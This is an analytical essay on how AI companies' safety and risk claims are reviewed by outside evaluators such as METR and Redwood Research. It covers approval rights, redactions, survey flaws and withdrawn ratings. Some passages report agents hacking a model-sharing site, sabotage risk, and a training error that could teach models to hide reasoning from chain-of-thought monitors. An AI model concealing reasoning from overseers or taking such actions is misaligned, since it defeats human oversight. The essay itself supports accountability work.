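On tacit knowledge, the models pass by one standard and fail by the other. OpenAI published part of its standard when it called 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench an "indicative threshold". But it did not say whether a model must beat the experts on all the tests, on most of them, or only on those about protocols, or which experts it must beat.

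Suppose for simplicity that a model gets a single score and is High if that score reaches a threshold. OpenAI's public claim is then that the score is below the threshold. A reader who knows the score but not the threshold can't show that the claim is false, because some higher threshold would always make it true. The published claim would read the same if the company had raised the threshold after seeing the score. OpenAI may well have fixed its thresholds in advance and stuck to them. That would restrain its own staff, but outsiders would still have to take the company's word for it, which a check should make unnecessary.

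A company could reasonably prefer judgment to fixed thresholds, because tests go out of date and a rigid pass mark could let through a dangerous model that did badly on one flawed test. Judgment can also make a company more careful, as when OpenAI recently chose to treat another product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. But a developer can publish a threshold and still depart from it, as long as it discloses the departure and explains why, so that readers can challenge the decision.

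METR would prefer developers to publish defined thresholds and not change them for each new model. Because new tests keep appearing, it also suggests a compromise: developers could update the thresholds regularly but show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. This would take little effort, and disclosing the thresholds, unlike disclosing the test questions, seems unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

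### The company's power over the reviewer's text

METR worked on gpt-oss under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI asked for one material edit. METR had compared the early draft with the published paper to explain what happened to its request for clear criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove that comparison because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential.

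Comparing a draft with the final paper is the best way to see what a review achieved, and the edit removed that comparison on the point where METR was least satisfied. Companies do have good reason to protect drafts, since people write more freely if nobody will quote their first attempt.

OpenAI had reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 in the same way. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had removed: details of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said the removals did not affect the report's conclusions or tone. With such a list, readers at least know what kind of material is missing.

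OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025. The terms were the same as those later used for GPT-5.6 Sol. The contract gave OpenAI the right to block some conclusions, but both sides informally understood that it would look only for confidential material. In a dispute, the contract would have overridden that understanding.

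Lawyers and engineers can recognise a trade secret, so it is also odd to give this job to a communications team, whose role is to protect the company's reputation. Having that team approve the report doesn't prove that anyone softened it, but it gives people with a reason to soften it the opportunity.

OpenAI approved the gpt-oss account even though METR criticised the missing thresholds in it, which is some evidence in METR's favour beyond its own word. But the public sees only the reports that were approved, so it could not tell from them whether a company had blocked one report in ten or none.

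Besides needing OpenAI's approval, METR relied on the company for information. Its conclusion that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risk rested partly on statements from OpenAI, including that the company had not trained the model to hide its reasoning and knew of no evidence that would contradict METR's main results. METR published a summary of these statements and warned that it had not verified them. It also had little time. On November 12 OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected its tests, and METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, when it had either just collected the new results or had yet to collect them.

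Confidentiality can also affect what a reviewer says elsewhere. In a policy on confidential information, METR (2026) tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. The rule protects the access METR needs, but the people who know most about a company's evidence may have to stay quiet when the company overclaims, unless public information is enough to show the overclaim.

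### What changed in 2026

METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and non-public information about how the companies used them, but none of the four had a right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response.

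The companies could also redact or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR flagged a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could withdraw without public notice if it had not yet approved any of its information for the report. Readers therefore could not have known whether a fifth company had taken part and left because it disliked how the work was going.

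METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Leaving out weak claims is normal good practice, but METR also said that the relationship had influenced some of its judgments, such as how hard to push back on redactions. Contract terms cannot remove that influence.

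OpenAI did not make the better terms standard. In June, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol again needed OpenAI's approval. In August, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, work on its premises for a total of six days. They investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

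A statement like that is useful, but it covers only what the company removed. In its own post on the incident, Redwood Research disclosed that OpenAI had given feedback beyond redactions, and that the investigators had edited "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. Some of those edits may have made the post fairer, but outside readers can't tell which ones without seeing the earlier version.

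### Approval of a company's own research

Employees have less protection than METR. An outside reviewer can refuse a contract or complain about its terms, but a researcher whose employer blocks a paper usually has to accept the decision or quit.

In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", such as face analysis and the classification of people by race, gender or politics. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams. According to internal messages and interviews, Google asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers who wrote a paper on recommendation systems to "strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. Google declined to comment. Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, had said earlier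 that month that the company supported research on AI ethics and was working to improve its review of papers.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research and put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee said the company had stopped a study that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

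Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that at least two researchers had left partly for this reason. According to Wired's sources, one of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. OpenAI answered that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but also build solutions. METR now lists Cunningham among its technical staff.

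The evidence is strongest for Google, because Reuters had internal documents and a draft paper to compare with its sources' accounts. The Financial Times and Wired relied more on unnamed sources, some of whom may have had grievances. None of the three stories shows how often the companies blocked or softened papers. The reported motives also differ. Keeping a new training method from competitors is a loss to science but doesn't mislead anyone about safety, whereas holding back an unfavourable comparison can.

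Selective approval can produce an overclaim even when every published sentence is true. A company's researchers might finish ten equally good studies, five favourable to its products and five unfavourable. If managers block four of the unfavourable ones, the public sees five favourable results and one unfavourable result. Each paper may be careful and accurate, so a reader who checks them all will find no errors.

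### Telling a test of evidence from protection of reputation

Review can improve a company's claims, so a request for changes proves little by itself. The reason for the request matters more. METR asked OpenAI to fix a faulty test and to train its model harder, and either change could have produced a worse result for the company, whereas a request for a positive tone can only favour the company. One way to judge a requested edit is to ask whether the reviewer would have wanted it if the findings had been favourable. The Financial Times's account of Google DeepMind is mixed by that standard, because the same employee said the company had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of seeming hostile to a rival.

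It also matters whether the reviewer can disagree in public. OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft about an error in training some of its models. The error let automated graders see the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. This could teach a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, where people might notice them. OpenAI argued that the error had probably done little damage.

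Redwood Research's reviewer could not at first evaluate some of the main claims because the draft left out crucial information. OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions. In a verdict published separately, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, judging that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had raised. But the reviewer also said that the most important fact still missing was the amount of training involved, which OpenAI considers commercially sensitive.

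The missing number matters because even weak pressure can add up over enough training. The reviewer guessed that a run might involve ten trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. If the error affected 1.5% of the training and changed the grades by as much as 1%, then

10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1,500,000,000

The result is roughly equivalent to 1.5 billion tokens of training directly on the chain of thought, more than in almost any published experiment on the problem. OpenAI's own experiments showed no substantial effect. The reviewer found them compelling for the properties they measured, but they did not measure whether a model would stop mentioning rare bad intentions. The reviewer thought the post looked very reasonable for a reader who trusts OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" for one who assumes the worst about whatever OpenAI left out.

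Redwood hoped to do more work of this kind and invited other companies to get in touch, so it had some reason to be agreeable. But its review gave readers an outsider's estimate of how far the evidence supported the company's conclusion, which the gpt-oss log lacked. The log did show which advice OpenAI had taken. A company could publish both a review and a log, and let the reviewer say without the company's approval whether anything important is missing.

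## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has mostly reviewed finished arguments from Anthropic, whereas in the gpt-oss review it commented on tests that OpenAI had yet to run. Anthropic writes a risk report that reaches a conclusion, such as that a risk is very low, and METR judges whether the reasons in the report support it. This is about as direct a check on overclaiming as an outside organisation can make. Five of these reviews appeared between October 2025 and November 2026, and METR's access to evidence varied a lot between them.

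| Review | Subject | What METR worked from |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, Anthropic's internal review of it, written answers, interviews |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
| May 2026 | Risk from automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Confidential supplement, survey questions, correspondence, material from the March review |
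| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Internal version of the August 2026 risk report |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated research by Anthropic's models of July 15 | Private version of the August report, extensive internal data, about fifteen interviews |

### Three grades for each claim

METR picks out the main claims in a report and grades each on three things. Analytical rigour covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic's confidence matches its evidence. Adequacy of information covers whether Anthropic explains its evidence clearly or leaves ambiguities it could easily clear up. The third grade reflects whether METR itself agrees with the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere.

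METR grades rigour and information as "sufficient", "significant issue" ("non-critical" in the pilot) or "critical issue". An issue is critical if it is bad enough to make METR disagree with the report's key conclusion.

Two of these terms are easy to misread. "Adequacy of information" does not measure the strength of the evidence, so a company can get "sufficient" for clearly explaining weak evidence, as happened in May 2026. "Critical" depends on whether METR ends up disagreeing, so a poorly supported claim can avoid that grade if METR believes it for other reasons, which also happened that month.

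### The pilot and the March review

In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen and claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

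Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the report internally, and METR reviewed it externally in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR read an unredacted draft of the internal review. It also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report, and sent the company a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgment would depend on. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

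METR agreed with the main conclusion and with the claims about all nine routes to sabotage, but only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning and had no stable dangerous goals. Anthropic had not said how complex a task must be before the model would fail to hide its reasoning, and METR thought that simple misaligned thoughts might go unnoticed. It warned that some of the conclusions Anthropic drew from the claim about hidden reasoning might be overconfident. Anthropic also made a smaller argument that the model probably couldn't carry out complicated plans, since users could easily trick it. METR thought this was barely any evidence, because being easy to trick has little to do with being capable.

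METR's review led Anthropic to change the report before publishing it. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic resolved more issues than this drop suggests, because some of those in the final version were new.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether they affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in the public report that it had given METR details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought it appropriate to keep those details redacted, but this meant readers had to rely on METR's judgment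 that the conclusion also covered Opus 4.1.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one dated February 11 and a revised one that it received on March 3. It published both reviews with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what had changed between drafts. OpenAI had asked METR to remove this kind of comparison from its gpt-oss account. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February version, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

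One weakness of this method is that METR reviewed the March 3 document and expected the public report to resemble it in content, "though not necessarily in exact wording". It promised a further review if later changes materially affected its opinion. That is practical, but changing a few words can turn a claim into an overclaim, so somebody still has to compare the final text with the one METR read.

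### May 2026: a survey of sixteen people

The May review is the most useful of the five for studying overclaiming, because METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion and still found the argument for it inadequate. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. The argument went roughly like this:

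1. Opus 4.6 can't easily take over the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. So it is not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research is a good early indicator for other kinds of research.
4. So the risk from automated research in any field is very low.

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so the first step depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that the key question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an "L4", Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

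Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five still never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

In the risk report, this became "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR thought that sentence was inaccurate. It suggested saying instead that one participant had not directly answered, and that after follow-up the other fifteen put the chance below 50%.

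The miscount involves only one person, but METR's wording is also much more informative. Someone who read only Anthropic's sentence could think that 16 people had confidently answered "no". METR's version shows that Anthropic had to follow up with some participants, and that a "no" could mean any probability below 50%.

The 50% option is the bigger problem. The survey would give the same result whether all fifteen people thought there was a 2% chance or a 45% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even though a 45% chance would not be reassuring.

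METR had several other objections to the survey:

- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested higher risk. METR rated this a minor issue and saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations. But if the question confused some of those five, it may also have confused some of the other eleven, and a follow-up with the five alone could not reveal that.
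- The survey's title and opening told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people towards a low answer.
- METR had run randomised trials on how AI affects programmers' productivity, and the experience had made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately in a survey.

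The later steps had gaps too. METR thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research, but wanted an explicit argument for it. It also pointed out that the danger Anthropic was worried about doesn't require full automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, research could still speed up enormously.

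METR's grades, from the version of its review that assumes Anthropic would correct the survey result, were as follows.

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
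| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

The "uncertain" in the second row is probably the most important entry, because it shows that METR would not endorse the claim connecting Anthropic's findings about the model to its conclusions about risk.

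### Why METR accepted a conclusion it found unsupported

METR wrote that if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own test results for Opus 4.6, and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately sent METR information about internal use, benchmark trends and the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but not enough without the outside evidence.

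Whether the risk was very low was a separate question from whether Anthropic had shown that it was. Anthropic's conclusion could be correct even if its argument was flawed, and other evidence could confirm the conclusion without fixing the argument.

On this account, Anthropic's February claim was an overclaim even though it was probably true. The months of public use can't justify the claim, because they came after Anthropic published it. The private evidence is relevant, but METR did not think it was sufficient.

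The outside evidence also explains why the table has no critical issues. METR said that without this evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if the answers weren't good enough. The summary "METR agrees and found no critical issues" would therefore be accurate, but it would leave readers with almost the opposite of the review's main finding.

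METR expected Anthropic to revise the report to make clear that one respondent had never directly said the threshold was not met, so it wrote two reviews. The first covered the report as it stood on April 27, and the second accounted for the expected changes. In the second, METR removed one significant and one minor issue and raised no further objection to how Anthropic presented the evidence.

This correction would fix the sentence, but the report would still rely on a survey of 16 people in which the lowest risk they could choose was "below 50%". For future surveys, METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write in any percentage, along with more participants and neutral wording. It also wanted Anthropic to track earlier signs of acceleration, such as how quickly its algorithms were becoming more efficient.

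The review was also slow. METR began on March 6, sent Anthropic its disagreements on March 25 and finished the two versions of its review at the end of April. By then it had to add that its conclusions did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model. A careful review is less useful if the company has a stronger model by the time the review is published.

### November 2026: "not yet by a factor of 2"

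By August the question had changed from whether AI could replace Anthropic's researchers to how much it was speeding them up. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, in its August risk report, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety framework has two parts. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in its models' capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from other causes, such as faster growth in computing power.

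METR read the private version of the report, which according to Brinsa was less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times for one of the company's main indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

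The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, but "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe an acceleration of 1.2 as easily as one of 1.97, and it gave readers no hint that the company thought it might already have passed 2. The statement was a mild overclaim because it implied more certainty than Anthropic had. Even a very careful outside reader couldn't have caught this, because the doubt appeared only in the private version.

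METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

METR published a much larger study on the same day, based on work at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. METR examined Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

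| Analysis | Recent pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it makes the main estimate look more precise than it is. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

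Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's "plausible" seems the best supported of the three. One reason is the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained earlier pace. If that had been, say, 20% above the average, the main estimate would come down to

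1.9 / 1.2 ≈ 1.6

which is below the threshold. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may indeed have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. On the other hand, the upper end of METR's range is well above two, so "not yet" was no safer than "already".

Private data mattered to this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump, not a lasting change in pace. The scores of unreleased models made that explanation much less likely. However, METR got those scores from Anthropic and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

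### From a veto to a right to redact

METR did its early reviews on terms that let Anthropic stop publication. For the May review, Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto the whole review. It did neither, and nothing Anthropic published suggests that it wanted to. METR was free throughout to say publicly that it was reviewing the report. This was a useful protection, because if Anthropic had vetoed the review, people would have noticed that the promised review never appeared.

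In September, METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR (2026) drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers of the card might reasonably take the summary for METR's unedited words. METR had access to the model for ten business days but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

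On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto its conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, added that the team had company hardware, a place to work, and almost as much freedom to use internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

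*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published five days later, still followed the old rules because METR had agreed to it before the announcement. The reviewers disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. They called the review "relatively lightweight" because they had worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept their conclusions.

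The terms METR listed for the November publications are a clear improvement on a veto. They gave Anthropic only a right to redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on what it had removed.

But Anthropic used its new, narrower right much more than the old one. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

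Cotra notes that the redacted evidence included METR's reasons for thinking that AI was behind most of the current acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, it also included METR's analysis of what might slow progress. Those are two of the most important questions in the study. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

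Anthropic's reason is serious. A detailed account of how the company sped up its research could help its competitors do the same, and faster AI research is the risk that METR was assessing. But a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would remove the same pages and could give the same reason. In the 2025 pilot, METR said publicly that it had examined the redactions and found them justified. This time, Brinsa observes, METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it.

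*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The May review would rate AAL-1 at best, because METR judged a single report using summaries and answers from the company. The autumn study went deeper, but it also had an end date, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. Permanent employee-like access should move METR further up the scale, but still far short of AAL-4 as long as METR depends on Anthropic to show it the right records.

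### How independent METR is

Anthropic did not pay METR for the autumn study, but it did give METR free use of its models, which Bot Mutiny reports METR used mostly for data analysis. This is a much smaller conflict of interest than a fee, and METR could presumably have analysed the data in some other way.

Anthropic has a different arrangement with its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture, and that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that would lose a large contract by upsetting its client has a reason to be gentle. METR would lose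 only its access, but it needs that access to do this work.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and because its people are too close to Anthropic's. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

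No regulator appointed METR to review Anthropic's risk reports, and legally required audits would be harder for a company to end. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

The charge that METR is too friendly to Anthropic is weaker, at least judging by METR's published work. In May, when Anthropic could have vetoed the review, METR told the public that the company's evidence was inadequate and that it had misreported its own survey. The November findings are weaker evidence against the charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a report that the company's models are improving twice as fast is unlikely to hurt its business. The finding that went against Anthropic's interests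 was that the company had plausibly crossed a threshold while telling the public that the speed-up was below a factor of two.

### Whether the evidence has to be public first

Before the new terms were announced, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verification was premature. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra thinks the field first needs much more concrete evidence from companies and outside investigators, with as much of it public as possible.

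Cotra gives three reasons for making it public. First, companies could learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share privately with competitors. Second, scientists outside the industry, who gain less from speed, could help set standards. Third, people could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it did a good job, and a company could choose a friendly evaluator without being caught. Readers would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they would no longer have to trust its judgment on every difficult question.

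METR's reasons for crediting AI in the November study were redacted, so a sceptic who thinks that hiring explains most of Anthropic's acceleration can't examine them. Cotra noted the redaction but still called the study the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. People who know and trust METR's researchers can reasonably change their views because of such a report, but a legislator or a scientist elsewhere has less basis for doing so. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

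But Cotra's argument applies better to some claims than to others. "The risk is very low" is too vague for anyone to verify cleanly. The claim that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold is specific, and METR used correspondence the public has never seen to show that it was wrong. METR could also compare "not yet by a factor of 2" with the private version of the same report. An evaluator with confidential access can already catch specific overclaims like these, as long as the company lets it publish what it finds.

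## Corrections and withdrawn safety claims

AI developers have no common rules for correcting a published sentence that a reviewer has shown to be wrong. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its sentence about the survey of 16 employees but tells readers to rely on METR's review of the original text, so a record of the first version survives. Scientific journals' shared rules are a useful standard for a documented correction, which is a dated public notice of what an earlier statement got wrong and what replaces it.

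### What journals ask for

The best-known rules come from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors. COPE (2020) asks that a retraction notice link to the article, name who is retracting it, give the reasons in neutral language, appear promptly and be free to read. For smaller errors, medical editors follow ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control*. The journal publishes a notice detailing the changes, posts a new version with the dates of the changes, and archives every earlier version. Earlier versions must carry a prominent note that a newer one exists.

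A journal correction is for a small error that leaves the conclusion standing, and a retraction is for clearly unreliable findings, according to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. An expression of concern warns readers about a credible but unresolved problem. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) now recommends one if an investigation will take several months. For serious but honest mistakes, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) also allows a journal to retract a paper and republish a corrected version.

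ICMJE limits corrections to errors of fact that the authors should have recognised at the time. A scientist who changes their mind because of new evidence doesn't need to issue one. This distinction is useful for AI companies, which revise their risk estimates both to fix errors and to reflect new evidence.

Journals often fall short of these rules. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that some notices contain only a statement that the paper has been retracted. Even a good notice may not stop people from using the claim. Hsiao and Schneider, in *Continued use of retracted papers* (2021), examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited an article after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Peng, Romero and Horvát, in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers* (2022), found that most online attention to a flawed paper had usually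 faded before the journal retracted it. A correction therefore mainly helps people who look up the original later, so the notice has to be on the original.

### A safety rating that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk that its models would help someone produce known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The rating relied partly on classifiers that check conversations in real time and block dangerous answers. Anthropic described the report as an assessment of its activities "as a whole". The protections listed in the report included manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers.

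In its next risk report, on August 14, Anthropic disclosed that the filters should have covered contractors who talk to its models and rate the answers, but had not run on those contractors' platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Some 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer, so Anthropic's normal monitoring could not flag them.

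Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". Nothing suggests that the company knew about the gap in February, but the original rating was still an overclaim because it covered the whole company and the evidence for it left out a platform with 50,000 users.

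Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people sent during the affected period for misuse, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

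This is reassuring, though less than the size of the search might suggest. Staff read only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so the result depends on how much misuse Sonnet 5 missed. The random sample of 30 was small. If Anthropic drew it from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, up to about 9% of them, or roughly 35, could still contain misuse even though the sample contained none. Anthropic also checked its own records, without an outside reviewer.

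Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Mowshowitz doubts that short conversations are as harmless as Anthropic assumes. But Anthropic's other argument for the new rating, that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", doesn't depend on what the contractors did. A company that missed a gap this large for eleven months should be less confident that its other safeguards work as described, even if nobody exploited this one.

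The content of this correction is good by the journals' standard, because Anthropic said what it had got wrong and why, and gave a new rating. The placement is worse, because the new rating is in section 4.6.1 of a 186-page document about the following period, where Mowshowitz found it. A security blogger called the new rating a "quiet retroactive downgrade" in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Under ICMJE's rules, the February report itself would also need a prominent notice, because people will keep opening and citing it.

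The timing is also a problem. If Anthropic found the gap in April, when it closed it, the old rating stood uncorrected for about four more months. The company needed time to search the transcripts, but it could have issued an expression of concern in April, saying that the rating was under review because the filters had not covered some users.

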